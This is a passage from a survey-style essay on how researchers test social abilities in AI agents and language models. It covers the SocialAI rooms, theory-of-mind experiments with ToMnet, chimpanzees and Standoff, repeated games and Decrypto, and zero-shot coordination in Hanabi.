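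The other low scores need different explanations. In ShowMe, the partner does nothing until the agent makes eye contact, and the agent can't win until the partner has left. An agent that made eye contact and then pressed any of the three switches would still succeed about a third of the time. A score of zero therefore suggests that the agents never had anything to imitate, so the room hardly tested imitation. In Help, pressing either switch at random would succeed about half the time, much better than the agents' 12%. Most of the time the agents didn't press any switch, so their low score didn't come from misreading which door their partner wanted.

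### Finding the cause of a failure

An agent may fail a social task for non-social reasons. To test whether the social part was too hard, Kovač and colleagues simplified or varied three of the rooms and looked at what changed.

Kovač and colleagues removed the lying guide from TalkItOut. The plain PPO agent's success rate stayed at 25%, but the agent with the exploration bonus reached 99.6% in the SocialAI 0.1 experiment. The bonus rewarded it for hearing new sentences, which led it to talk to people and allowed it to discover that following directions worked. With the liar present, the bonus didn't help and may have hurt, since the agent's success rate fell to 12% in the larger study. The researchers concluded that the agents couldn't infer that someone had bad intentions.

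The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion, because removing the liar also makes the task shorter. The agent no longer has to visit the wizard, remember a name or find the right guide. A fairer comparison would replace the liar with an honest guide who doesn't know the way, and have the wizard say which guide does. The agent would then need as many conversations as in the original task, but without dealing with bad intentions.

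A success would have been ambiguous too. The liar chooses a wrong door afresh each time someone asks. If the choice is random among the three wrong doors, asking the liar twice gives different answers two times out of three. An agent could skip the wizard, ask one guide twice, and go to the other guide if the answers differ. It would pick the right door 83% of the time using only the rule that contradictory answers are useless. Kovač and colleagues count noticing the contradiction as a way of inferring ill intent, but the same rule would work on a guide who is confused.

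In the original CoinThief room, the thief sees a five-by-five square of tiles, smaller than the agent's own view, and also looks to one side, so the agent has to work out which coins fall within either view. Kovač and colleagues also tested a version that marked the coins the thief could see. The agent then only had to count marked coins, which requires no awareness of the thief. PPO's success rate rose from 45% to 81%, and from 47% to 75% with the exploration bonus. Counting and answering were therefore not the main obstacle in the original room, although they account for some of the remaining errors.

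The difference between 45% and 81% still doesn't measure only perspective-taking, because with the marking the agent also no longer has to remember where the thief looked. In the original room, the agent's seven-point advantage over Unsocial PPO is small but probably real, given sixteen runs of each, so the agent did use some information about the thief. Unsocial PPO probably scored as well as it did because the thief always starts next to the agent and tends to see the coins near them both.

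The Help task produced the clearest contrast. As the one who leaves, the agents reached almost perfect scores within two million steps. When they had to be the helper, they behaved as though they still had to leave, and occasionally pressed a switch by accident. They had learned their own role but nothing about what their partner was doing. But the agents faced a harsher test than children did. Fletcher and colleagues let children learn the new role and counted how many trials they needed, while Kovač and colleagues tested the agents in it without any practice.

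### Building rooms from a parameter tree

The SocialAI School (2023) dealt with some of these problems by letting experimenters change a single feature of a room. It describes the possible rooms with a parameter tree. Some nodes are parameters, such as the kind of hint, and the program picks one value for each. Other nodes are values, which may bring in further parameters. For example, if the program picks a room in which the partner has information, it must also pick the objects, the introduction and the hint, whereas for a collaborative room it must pick a problem and the agent's role.

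The information rooms have six kinds of object. The agent may have to introduce itself by making eye contact, saying "Help, please", or doing both at once, though some rooms require no introduction. The partner then points, names a colour, says how "hot" or "cold" the agent is, or demonstrates what to do. This gives 96 combinations, not counting variations in colour and position, and the program generates a new room for every episode.

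Most of these rooms have an asocial version, which removes the partner and changes the room so that the agent can finish the task alone. In this version, an information room contains only the right object, so the agent has nothing to ask about. In a collaborative room, the partner's part of the task is already done. The asocial version lets an agent learn how a door or a marble works without learning anything about partners.

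In the two-door test, agents did no better than chance at following a partner's pointing, even though they had already learned to use a door. Agents also learned to follow two kinds of verbal hint in training but failed to transfer the skill to doors with either. When the partner named the colour of the right object, they reached 95.9% in training. With "hot" and "cold" they averaged 71.4%, but two of the eight training runs had collapsed to zero, so the other six must have averaged about 95%.

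The parameter tree could help an experimenter tell whether an agent fails because it lacks social understanding or because the scene looks unfamiliar. The experimenter could let the agent practise with two doors and a partner who names the right colour, and with boxes and a partner who points. The test would then use doors and a partner who points, so only the combination would be new. An agent that still failed would have learned pointing separately for each object.

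### A test for shared attention

In the pointing rooms, the agent can assume that every hint is meant for it. To test the recursive part of joint attention, Kovač and colleagues added a misleading hint. Before the agent made eye contact, the partner named the colour of one of the two objects at random. After eye contact, the partner named the colour of the correct object. The agent was supposed to learn that only hints given within the shared interaction count, but it didn't learn to tell the two kinds of hint apart well enough to solve the task. Kovač and colleagues suspect that the early hints were especially confusing because they were correct half the time.

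Even if the agent had passed, the test would have been weak evidence of joint attention. An agent could solve it completely by following a simple rule, "ignore any colour you hear before eye contact", without representing that the partner knows they are attending together. In a stronger test, the partner would make eye contact with the agent, then turn and address someone else, so that the agent could not pass by relying on the order of events alone.

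In the imitation test, the partner used an object correctly and the agent had to copy the action. But the agent could also learn by itself, over many episodes, which objects to push and which to open. An agent with a small exploration bonus mastered the training rooms this way, without paying attention to its partner. Its training score was therefore not evidence that it could imitate, and it failed when it met a new kind of object, for which only the demonstration could help.

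The agents did better at keeping out of sight. In a room modelled on a study of chimpanzees competing for food, the agent got a reward for eating an apple only when its partner wasn't looking. It did better than a copy that couldn't see the partner, so it must have used the partner's position or gaze. It did worse than an agent in a room with no partner, which could eat at any time. Even an agent that tracked its partner perfectly might not match that performance, because it would sometimes have to wait.

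### Swapping roles

The School's role-reversal experiment more closely resembled the experiment with children. In MarblePass, one player pushes a marble to the right-hand side of the room, and the other then pushes it to a device that produces an apple for each of them. Kovač and colleagues trained an agent in the second role, then measured how quickly it learned the first.

The comparison agent had practised on the asocial version of the task, where the marble is already on the right-hand side. Both agents therefore knew how to move around and push a marble, but only one had worked with a partner. Almost any experience would have looked like an advantage if the comparison agent had been untrained. This control is stricter than the one Fletcher and colleagues used with children, because their comparison group had no experience with the apparatus.

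The agent with a partner learned the new role slightly more slowly than the asocial agent. Kovač and colleagues think it had learned to wait for its partner, whereas the asocial agent had learned to push the marble straight away, which the new role also requires. If they are right, the asocial agent wasn't a neutral control, because the other agent's habit of waiting could have hidden a small benefit from having watched its partner.

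A second experiment reduced this problem by also training both agents on six other collaborative tasks, in both roles, for a total of thirteen environments. The two agents then showed no significant difference. Varied practice seems to have weakened the habit of waiting, but it didn't teach the agents anything measurable about their partner's role. One caption in the paper says that the agents do show role reversal, but it is most likely missing a "not", since the text and the learning curves show the opposite.

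The difference between the agents' result and the children's fits Tomasello's theory, but it doesn't show that the agents lacked a bird's-eye view in particular. PPO rewards an agent for its own successful actions, so predicting what its partner will do next is rewarded only when it helps with the agent's own next move. In MarblePass, the agent can wait for the marble to arrive. A task that required it to prepare for the partner's move would give it a reason to learn about the other role.

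### Learning a routine with help

Scaffolding gave more encouraging results. In the hardest information rooms, the agent had to say "Help, please" while making eye contact, which means that it and its partner faced each other, and then follow "hot" and "cold" hints to the right object. The agent's language has four templates and sixteen nouns, which make 64 possible sentences, so an agent exploring at random will seldom say the right one during eye contact. Even when it does, it still has to interpret the hints before it gets an apple.

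A plain PPO agent trained only on these rooms failed to learn them. Kovač and colleagues trained two others on a mixture of easier and harder rooms until they reached a set success rate, then on the hardest rooms alone. One agent practised with all four kinds of introduction. The other also practised in rooms where the partner fetched the apple, and in the easiest of these the agent only had to walk up and eat it. Both agents learned the full routine, and the one with more help learned it faster.

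Changing the agent instead of the rooms also worked. An agent with no scaffolding reached 97.9% on the same routine when it was given an exploration bonus for hearing new sentences. This suggests that the main obstacle was finding the routine, not remembering it or carrying it out.

The scaffolding differed from Bruner's. In the pyramid study, the adult watched the child and decided when to step back. In the School, a program drew rooms of mixed difficulty and changed the mixture once, when the agent's score was high enough, and the scripted partner had no part in this decision. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training on a graded series of tasks, which machine-learning researchers call curriculum learning, helps an agent learn a social routine. It provides no evidence about whether an agent can use a teacher who adapts to it, or show a teacher clearly enough where it needs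 help.

The agents also learned only one routine. DiverseExit, which has twelve kinds of partner, requires something closer to Bruner's idea because the agent has to recognize which frame applies. No agent in the 2021 study solved it, and the scaffolding experiment didn't include it.

### What twenty episodes can show

In the 2023 text version of the apple room, GPT-4 succeeded in 15 of 20 episodes when its worked examples included boxes, and in 11 of 20 when they showed the partner's hints only with other objects. Kovač and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 used the hint in the first case and chose at random in the second.

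If an agent always opens a box and ignores the hint, its number of successes follows the same distribution as heads in 20 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of at least $k$ successes is

$$P(X \ge k) = \frac{1}{2^{20}} \sum_{i=k}^{20} \binom{20}{i}$$

For 15 successes this is about 0.02, but for 11 it is about 0.41, so the second score is entirely compatible with guessing.

However, a score compatible with guessing doesn't show that GPT-4 guessed. Both scores are also compatible with the same success rate. If GPT-4's true success rate had been 65% in both conditions, it would have got 15 or more right about a quarter of the time, and 11 or fewer about a quarter of the time. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two small sets of successes and failures, gives a probability of about 0.32 for a difference at least this large when there is no real difference. The experiment therefore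 doesn't establish that changing the examples made GPT-4 worse. An experimenter would need roughly 90 episodes in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop from 75% to 55%.

The calculation also assumes that every failure was a wrong choice of box. In some, GPT-4 may have run out of its fifteen steps before opening one. If that happened in four of its nine failures with unfamiliar objects, it chose the right box in 11 of the 16 episodes in which it opened one. The probability of doing at least that well by guessing is about 0.10, so the result would fit random guessing less well. Reporting wrong boxes and unopened boxes separately would have been simple and would have made the result much clearer.

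Even a higher score wouldn't show whether GPT-4 understood why its partner gave a hint. In the text version, the hint was a single word such as "blue", and the description of the room included a "closed blue lockablebox", so a model could find the apple by matching the word "blue". It would still be responding to its partner's words, which the reinforcement-learning agents failed to do in several rooms.

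GPT-4 received only five worked examples and had to give its next action immediately. In the 2024 version of the paper, Kovač and colleagues called for experiments in which the model is trained further or reasons step by step before acting.

### Whether a script can be a social partner

A critic could use Tomasello's own account to object to the entire approach. On that account, joint attention requires both parties to be aware that they are sharing it, and a joint goal requires both to have it. A script that turns its head and waits for the agent's gaze has no awareness and no goal of getting an apple. It would follow that no agent in these tests has taken part in joint attention or collaboration, however well it scored. Kovač and colleagues strengthen the objection by insisting that social partners differ from complicated objects because they have changing intentions, moods and knowledge,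 which their own scripted partners mostly lack.

SocialAI's defence of scripted partners is that a script isolates one ability at a time, and the results largely support this. The tests could show that visible coins were the difficulty in CoinThief, or that practice with a partner added nothing in MarblePass, only because the partner behaved identically in every version.

Psychologists have faced a similar doubt about children. If an adult stops in the middle of a game and a child tries to bring the adult back, the child may see the adult as a partner, or may just need an adult to make the toy work. In *Collaborative partner or social tool?* (2012), children of 21 and 27 months played games that either did or didn't physically require a second person. Tomasello reports that they tried to re-engage the adult even in a game they knew they could play alone.

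An experimenter could run this test on an artificial agent with a scripted partner, since the partner only has to stop. But an agent trained in the School would almost certainly carry on alone. Its reward falls with every step, so trying to bring back a partner it doesn't need would only reduce its reward. In another experiment that Tomasello describes, most three-year-olds who had already received their own reward kept working until their partner had one too. In three of the School's seven collaborative tasks, both apples appear together. In the other four, one player opens a box with an apple in it first, but the other can then get its own apple without further help. The agent therefore never has to choose whether to keep working for its partner, and if it did, it would have no reason to stay. In both cases the obstacle is the reward rather than the script, because these agents are rewarded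 for getting apples, while Tomasello's theory is partly about wanting to do things together.

Some abilities require a partner who can adapt. Two people who keep misunderstanding each other may invent a new signal, and a teacher may notice that a pupil is lost and try another explanation. The frames in SocialAI are fixed in advance, and Kovač and colleagues list negotiated frames as a goal for later work. A scripted partner also can't help an agent that has misunderstood the task. In ShowMe, the partner waits the whole episode for eye contact, whereas a person would probably walk over and wave. An agent that scores zero with the scripted partner might therefore have some success with a person, though much of it would be due to the person's help.

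## Theory of mind: tracking what a partner sees and believes

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others see, know, believe and want. The term dates from 1978, when Premack and Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. An agent without it can still learn to follow a pointing finger, but will struggle when its partner acts on different information. The CoinThief room tested a small part of this ability by requiring the agent to count only the coins a thief could see.

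### Seeing, knowing and believing

Perspective-taking means working out what someone else can see. Attributing knowledge goes further, because people also know about things that are out of sight. Someone who watched you put your keys in a drawer still knows where they are after leaving the room. If you then move the keys, that person has a false belief and will open the wrong drawer. Someone who never saw the keys doesn't know where they are, so their behaviour is harder to predict. Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, describe the typical order in which children learn about other minds. Children first understand that people can want different things, then that they can believe different things, then that they can be ignorant, then that they can be wrong, and finally that they can hide what they think or feel.

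The classic test of false belief uses two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally hides a marble and leaves, and Anne moves it. A child passes the test by saying that Sally will look where she left it. Anne has to move the marble because otherwise a child could answer correctly by saying where it is, without thinking about Sally.

In *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (2000), Hare, Call and colleagues tested perspective-taking without language. When two chimpanzees compete for food, the dominant one gets nearly everything it can see and reach. The researchers put a dominant and a subordinate animal on opposite sides of a room with two pieces of food, one of which only the subordinate could see. Subordinates often got that piece. To check whether they were just watching where the dominant went and going elsewhere, the researchers gave them a small head start in some trials, so that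 they had to choose before the dominant came in. They still preferred the food that the dominant couldn't see.

In *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001) placed food on a subordinate chimpanzee's side of two barriers. Subordinates were more likely to approach the food if the dominant chimpanzee had not watched it being hidden (summarized in Hare, 2006). In both cases, the barrier blocked the dominant's view of the food when the subordinate chose, so the subordinate must have used information about what had happened earlier.

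Sceptics reply that the chimpanzees may have learned a rule about behaviour that involves no understanding of seeing. Tomasello and Call (2006), in *Do chimpanzees know what others see*, find such explanations ad hoc, partly because there is rarely evidence that the animals had the experiences needed to learn the rule. Most artificial agents have practised the test itself for millions of steps, so this defence doesn't work for them.

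### Predicting agents from their past behaviour

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a neural network, ToMnet, to watch other agents in grid worlds and predict what they would do next. It has three parts. The first turns each past episode $\tau_j$ of an agent into a list of numbers and adds the lists up to describe the agent's character. The second combines this description with what the agent has done so far in the current episode, to describe its present state of mind. The third uses both descriptions and the current layout $x$ to predict the agent's next action:

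$$e_{\text{char}} = \sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tau_j), \qquad e_{\text{mental}} = g(\tau_{\text{now}}, e_{\text{char}}), \qquad \hat{\pi} = p(x, e_{\text{char}}, e_{\text{mental}})$$

ToMnet trains on many agents to learn what agents are generally like, then predicts the behaviour of new ones from a few episodes. It is not given an agent's goals or told what the agent can see. In one experiment, some agents had a favourite object, and others were penalised so heavily for moving that they generally took whatever was closest. When an agent made a long detour to an orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would go for orange again from anywhere in a new room. If the agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet inferred a preference for that object with less confidence and predicted that the agent would again take whichever was nearest.

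To test false belief, Rabinowitz and colleagues used agents that saw only the five-by-five block of tiles around them. Each agent had to step on a star before collecting its favourite object, and with a probability of 10% the objects swapped places at that moment. An agent that had passed its favourite object on the way to a distant star would not see the swap, so it would turn back towards the old location. ToMnet saw the whole room, including the new location, and had not been trained on these agents. It still predicted that the agent would turn back, and it predicted a change of course when the swap happened in the agent's view. However, it did not learn a sharp boundary between swaps the agent could and could not see, and it predicted that even swaps well out of view would have some effect.

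ToMnet made much the same predictions when its training had included no swaps. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that a theory of mind that includes false beliefs can arise just from watching competent agents. But ToMnet may have learned only that agents react to what is near them and otherwise carry on as before. In a further experiment, agents had different fields of view, and ToMnet had to infer each one's range from its past behaviour. A simple rule would still produce roughly the same pattern if it included one adjustable number, the distance at which a given agent reacts to changes.

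ToMnet also only observes other agents and never has to act on its predictions. Rabinowitz and colleagues say an important next step is to build it into an agent that acts.

### Shortcuts in the food-competition test

Aru and colleagues warn that agents may pass theory-of-mind tests through shortcuts, without tracking what anyone sees or believes. They list possible shortcuts for several well-known experiments. An agent in a false-belief test like ToMnet's could use the positions of objects and the distances between them. In repeated games, an agent that seems to predict its partner might only be copying the partner's last move. They note that nobody has shown that the agents actually used these shortcuts.

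One of their examples is earlier work by several of them. In *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019), Labash, Aru and colleagues built a grid-world version of the chimpanzee experiment. A learning agent, the subordinate, gained 1,000 points for eating food that a dominant agent couldn't see and lost 1,000 for eating food that the dominant could see. The dominant and the food appeared in random positions within a five-by-five area, and the subordinate learned to take the food only when the dominant couldn't see it.

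The dominant had a 180-degree field of view, and the room contained no barriers. If it faced east, it could see everything to its east and nothing to its west. To work out what the dominant could see, the subordinate only had to compare two coordinates and check which way the dominant was facing. This shortcut works in an open room but would fail if a wall blocked the dominant's view. Testing the subordinate with walls after training it without them would have shown whether it had learned the shortcut or a more general grasp of lines of sight.

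In *Standoff*, Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues (2024) made the competition much harder to solve with one rule. A large and a small treat go into two of five boxes and may then change places. A wall sometimes blocks the opponent's view. The opponent heads for the best treat it has seen and always gets to a box first, so the player has to find the best treat that the opponent won't take.

Taking whichever treat the opponent hasn't seen fails in the trickiest trials. Suppose the large treat goes into a box while the wall blocks the opponent's view, and the opponent then sees the small treat go into another box. The wall goes back up, and the treats swap places. The opponent knows only about the small treat, so it goes to the box where it saw that treat placed. That box now contains the large treat, so the player should take the small one.

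Michelson and colleagues sorted the trials by whether the opponent had a true belief, a false belief or no belief about each treat. They trained neural networks by showing them the correct box, instead of rewarding them for finding it. The networks scored at least 97% on the kinds of trial they had trained on. They did poorly on other kinds unless the choice of treat they had learned was also correct there. Networks trained only on trials with no opponent or a fully informed one, as chimpanzees are before this test, did not generalize well to uninformed or misinformed opponents.

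This comparison puts the networks at a disadvantage, because chimpanzees have years of experience with other chimpanzees. In the networks' training, the opponent always took the large treat, which is consistent with both "it takes the best treat it has seen" and "it takes the large treat". In a follow-up, *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task*, Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda therefore added simple trials with uninformed opponents to some of the training. They also split the task into small steps, such as seeing the treats, noticing when the opponent's view was blocked, and choosing a box. A program with hand-written rules for every step solved every trial. The researchers then replaced the rules with small neural networks to see which steps an agent could learn from limited experience.

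Detecting when the opponent could see was the hardest step to learn. When a network performed only that step and was trained on the simpler trials, the program chose correctly in 40–52% of the hardest trials. Choosing any box at random would give 20%, but the program's other steps still located both treats, and choosing at random between those two boxes would give about 50%. The network therefore seems to have contributed nothing useful. By contrast, the network for seeing treats from the player's own position transferred almost perfectly.

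Michelson and colleagues also tried an idea from simulation theory, which holds that people understand others by using their own minds as a model. They made the player use the same network for its own reasoning and for modeling the opponent's. This didn't consistently improve performance on new kinds of trial. Knowing how to form beliefs from what it sees apparently helps a player little if it can't tell what its opponent sees.

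### From quizzes to repeated games

The first theory-of-mind tests for language models were mostly written stories with questions. According to *ToMBench* (2024), Kosinski and a separate team led by Bubeck reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did remarkably well on false-belief stories. Other researchers found that trivial changes to such stories led to wrong answers, and *FANToM* (2023) cites broader comparisons in which models remained below human level. Critics compared the models to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. In 2026, *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* reported that models could still reach up to 99% on some theory-of-mind tasks by exploiting accidental patterns in the data. Belief questions were especially vulnerable because a model can often answer them just by tracking where things are.

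Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most of these benchmarks have a flaw that better stories wouldn't fix. The benchmarks measure literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do. When a person correctly predicts that a colleague will be late, we assume they will use this prediction to decide when to arrive. A language model may make the right prediction when asked but then fail to use it when acting. Benchmarks should therefore measure functional theory of mind, which is how well an agent adapts its behaviour to its partner.

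They measure it by regret, the reward the agent missed by not playing the best possible response to this particular partner over $T$ rounds:

$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t^{*} - r_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the agent's reward in round $t$ and $r_t^{*}$ is the reward it would have got from the best response. Their simplest case is the game of rock, paper, scissors, with these payoffs for the agent:

| Agent plays | Partner plays rock | Partner plays paper | Partner plays scissors |
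|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Suppose the partner plays rock in all 100 rounds. An agent that always plays paper earns 100 points. An agent that plays all three moves equally often will win, lose and draw equally often, so its expected total is 0 points and its expected regret is 1 point per round.

Rock-paper-scissors is a good choice because an agent has to adapt to its partner to do well. An agent that always plays paper, the best response to rock, has a regret of 0 against a partner that always plays rock, 1 against one that always plays paper and 2 against one that always plays scissors. Its average regret against a partner chosen at random from these three is therefore 1 per round. In a game where this average was close to 0, an agent could do well against every partner with the same move, so a good score would be little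 evidence that it had noticed its partner.

Riemer and colleagues had language models play 100 rounds against partners that always made the same move, and separately asked the models to predict the partner's next move. They also calculated the regret each model would have had if it had played the best response to its own predictions. For comparison, they ran a small learning program that keeps a table of how well each move has worked.

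| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it had followed its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-based program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |

Llama 2 almost always predicted that its partner would play rock, but it played about as well as an agent choosing at random. Van Duijn and colleagues call this the knowing-doing gap. Against a partner that has played rock fifty times in a row, an even mix of moves gives up almost everything the agent could have won. The even mix is the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning that no opponent can exploit it, and Riemer and colleagues accept that this safety matters against a hostile opponent.

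The high prediction scores are weak evidence that the models understood their partner even in the literal sense. A program that always predicted a repeat of the partner's last move would be right in at least 99 of the 100 rounds. Language models are also trained to continue text, and a column of identical moves is very easy to continue. The results do clearly show that a model can predict its partner's moves correctly without acting on those predictions.

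The bad play may not have been a failure of theory of mind. In another experiment, Riemer and colleagues put the partner's actual next move into Llama 3 70B's prompt, so it had nothing left to predict. Its regret was still 0.238 per round, almost three times that of the table-based program. When they told it to maximize its reward but removed the record of earlier rounds, regret rose to 1.275, worse than playing at random. A model that is told that rock is coming and doesn't play paper has trouble working out or carrying out the winning reply. An asocial control could confirm this, for example by keeping the payoffs and sequence of moves but describing the moves as symbols on a machine.

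The distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step before answering, played better than the table-based program but predicted its partner's move only 63.7% of the time. It was also much less reliable with partners that reacted to its moves. Against a tit-for-tat partner, which copies the other player's last move, its regret in rock, paper, scissors was 0.906, compared with 0.224 for the table-based program. An agent that notices the copying can easily beat this partner by playing paper after rock, scissors after paper, and rock after scissors. The model's success against fixed partners seems to have come from finding moves that scored well, without working out how its partner chose.

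### Decrypto

Repeated matrix games make adaptation easy to measure, but the partner has no private information or beliefs to track. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) uses a board game that depends on what each player knows. Alice and Bob share four secret keywords, such as "star", "jazz", "thunder" and "plane", numbered one to four. Each turn, Alice receives a code of three different digits and gives one hint for each digit. For the code 2-3-4, she might say "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Bob and an eavesdropper, Eve, hear the hints and separately guess the code. Both then see the code, so Eve gradually learns which hints belong to which number.

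Eve wins if she guesses two codes or Bob misses two. Alice and Bob win if they survive eight turns. Alice therefore needs hints that Bob can understand because he knows the keywords, but that Eve can't work out from the earlier hints. If Eve has seen "lightning" and "Zeus" for the third keyword, "storm" would be a poor choice. Bob benefits from reasoning one level further, about what Alice thinks Eve will understand.

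Lupu and colleagues kept everything else in the game easy for a language model. It requires no maps, arithmetic or tools, only word associations, which language models learn in training. A player can still do badly because of odd associations, so the game doesn't completely isolate theory of mind. To test how well a player can do with associations alone, the researchers built simple players from GloVe and Word2Vec, two older methods that represent words as lists of numbers so that related words have similar lists. These players choose hints close to the keyword and match each hint to the closest keyword, without reasoning about anyone's beliefs.

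With these players on both sides of a team, the simple programs outperformed every language model that Lupu and colleagues tested in the same way. They were able to do so because they had agreed on a strategy in advance. With human partners, they failed completely. The researchers recorded ten games between human teams and a language-model Eve, then replayed them with a program in Bob's place:

| Player in Bob's role | Missed codes in ten games | Games won | Average length in turns |
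|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 11 | 40% | 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 with extended thinking | 12.7 | 17% | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o | 17.3 | 3% | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 18.7 | 7% | 5.5 |
| GloVe | 20 | 0% | 3.1 |

The comparison favours the human decoders because the human Alice could see which hints had confused her human partner and adjust the next ones. A model that took over received hints written in response to someone else's mistakes. As in the infant experiments with replayed mothers, the partner's half of the exchange was prerecorded and could not adapt. The sample is also small, and Claude 3.7 fell short of the human decoders by a little over two games out of ten. The gap between people and the other models is probably too large for either problem to explain.

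The best models did well as Eve. DeepSeek-R1 guessed 15 codes over the ten games and Claude 3.7 guessed 14, compared with 9 for GloVe. But human teams won 20% of their games against each of the three, so even in this role the best models did no better on the final result than GloVe, which only averages words.

Lupu and colleagues then interrupted the game to ask direct questions. In one experiment, they told Eve the keywords and asked what a second eavesdropper, who hadn't been told, would think they were. They based this on a test in which children learn that a sweets box contains pencils and must say what another child will expect to find in it. Most models did well on a lenient version, which accepted any answer other than the true keywords. On a strict version, which required the model's own guesses from before the reveal, none scored above 10%. Both scores are hard to interpret, because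 a model can pass the lenient version by naming almost any other words, while the strict version requires it to repeat four particular wrong guesses that another sensible eavesdropper might not make.

A second experiment, in which the researchers asked Alice to predict Eve's guess after writing her hints, gives clearer evidence. Eve guessed the code in about 52% of turns, but every model except Llama 3.1 70B predicted that she would do so nearly every time. They made this mistake even in the first turn, when Eve has no earlier hints and can only pick one of 24 codes at random. To predict correctly in that turn, a model needs no knowledge of words and only has to recognize that Eve doesn't know the keywords. Reminding the models of this in the prompt did not solve the problem. The models failed in the literal sense because they mispredicted Eve's guesses, and in the functional sense because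 Alice should have chosen different hints if she expected Eve to guess the code.

Newer reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 and OpenAI's o1, did worse on this question than the older Llama model, so it is risky to assume that theory of mind improves along with general ability. These scores are a poor guide to what the best current models can do with a live partner, because neither Riemer and colleagues nor Lupu and colleagues tested any model from 2026, and models have advanced a lot since the ones they tested. Van Duijn and colleagues still discussed the knowing-doing gap in October 2026, but the models they name in connection with such tests, such as GPT-4o, are also old.

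### From a score to an ability

More varied trials help distinguish theory of mind from a shortcut, because each can rule out some simpler rules. Aru and colleagues recommend looking inside the network as well. A researcher could train a simple classifier to predict from the network's internal activity whether the dominant can see the food. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present, but the agent may not be using it, so the researcher should also disable the part of the network that carries it. If the agent still avoids the food the dominant can see, it was relying on something else.

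Finding that an agent uses a shortcut wouldn't prove that it lacks theory of mind. Aru and colleagues point out that adults also fall back on habits and general knowledge when they are busy with something else. But unlike an agent that has only the shortcut, adults can do more when it fails. The most informative trials are therefore those where the shortcut and the partner's actual belief lead to different predictions.

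Failure is just as ambiguous. In *Mind Your Theory*, Wagner, Alon and colleagues divide a theory-of-mind task into two steps. The first is recognizing that the task calls for reasoning about someone's mind, and how deeply, and the second is reasoning correctly. They argue that most benchmarks overlook the first step. A model might be able to work out what Eve knows but not realize that it should. In Decrypto, though, the reminder about Eve's ignorance didn't help, so the trouble there is probably at least partly in the reasoning itself. In rock, paper, scissors, Llama 3 did badly even when it had no reasoning about its partner left to do, so its failure there is little evidence about its theory of mind.

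Riemer and colleagues would consider some of this irrelevant. They define theory of mind by what it achieves, and see no practical difference between an agent that represents its partner's mind and one that adapts equally well without doing so. On their definition, the table-based program has a good deal of functional theory of mind, although it stores only moves and payoffs. That is reasonable if the agent will play many rounds with one partner and can tolerate mistakes while it learns. But the table is useless in the first round with a new partner, when an agent that can work out what the partner has seen would already have some basis for predicting what the partner is likely to do.

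## Cooperating with unfamiliar partners

The word-association programs in Decrypto did well together but failed with people, who didn't share their strategy. A high score between agents that trained together can be just as misleading, so testers also use held-out partners, which weren't part of the agents' training.

### Private codes

Suppose Alice sees which of two boxes contains an apple and can flash a red or a green light. Bob sees only the light and then opens a box. Two teams train separately. In team 1, red comes to mean "left" and green "right", while team 2 settles on the reverse. Their success rates are:

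| | Bob from team 1 | Bob from team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice from team 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Alice from team 2 | 0% | 100% |

The self-play score is what a team achieves with its own members, and the cross-play score is what separately trained agents achieve together. If $\pi_A^1$ and $\pi_A^2$ are the strategies of team A's two players and $J$ is the expected total reward, then

$$J_{\text{SP}}(A) = J(\pi_A^1, \pi_A^2), \qquad J_{\text{XP}}(A,B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[J(\pi_A^1, \pi_B^2) + J(\pi_B^1, \pi_A^2)\right]$$

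Here both teams score 100% in self-play and 0% in cross-play. A Bob who ignored the light would find the apple half the time, so the mixed pairs do worse than they would without communication. Averages can hide this. If many teams trained and half of them learned each code, the average cross-play score would be about 50%, the same as guessing, even though each pair either always succeeded or always failed.

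Self-play also refers to a training method in which an agent practises with copies of itself. This training does not favour a code that a stranger could guess. Zero-shot coordination is the harder problem of getting independently developed agents to cooperate without any practice together.

### Hanabi and other-play

In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own. Together they build five stacks, one for each colour, by playing cards in order from one to five, for a maximum of 25 points. The third wrongly played card ends the game. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a token on a hint that points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. Tokens are scarce, so good players read more into hints than their literal content. Pairs trained by self-play go much further. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*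 (2023) gives the example of a pair in which the hint "blue" tells the partner to play the leftmost card.

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained twelve agents with a strong self-play method. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 when paired with each other. In one pair, a hint of the fifth colour meant "discard your first card" to one agent and "play your second card" to the other.

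A game with ten levers illustrates their remedy, other-play. Two strangers each pull a lever and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point, and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine 1-point levers, but separately trained agents have no way to agree on which, so they match one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. Agents trained by other-play choose the 0.9 lever, which two strangers can both identify because it is the only one with that value.

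Other-play leads agents to this choice by shuffling the partner's labels during training. Instead of its self-play score, team A maximizes its average score over all the possible shuffles:

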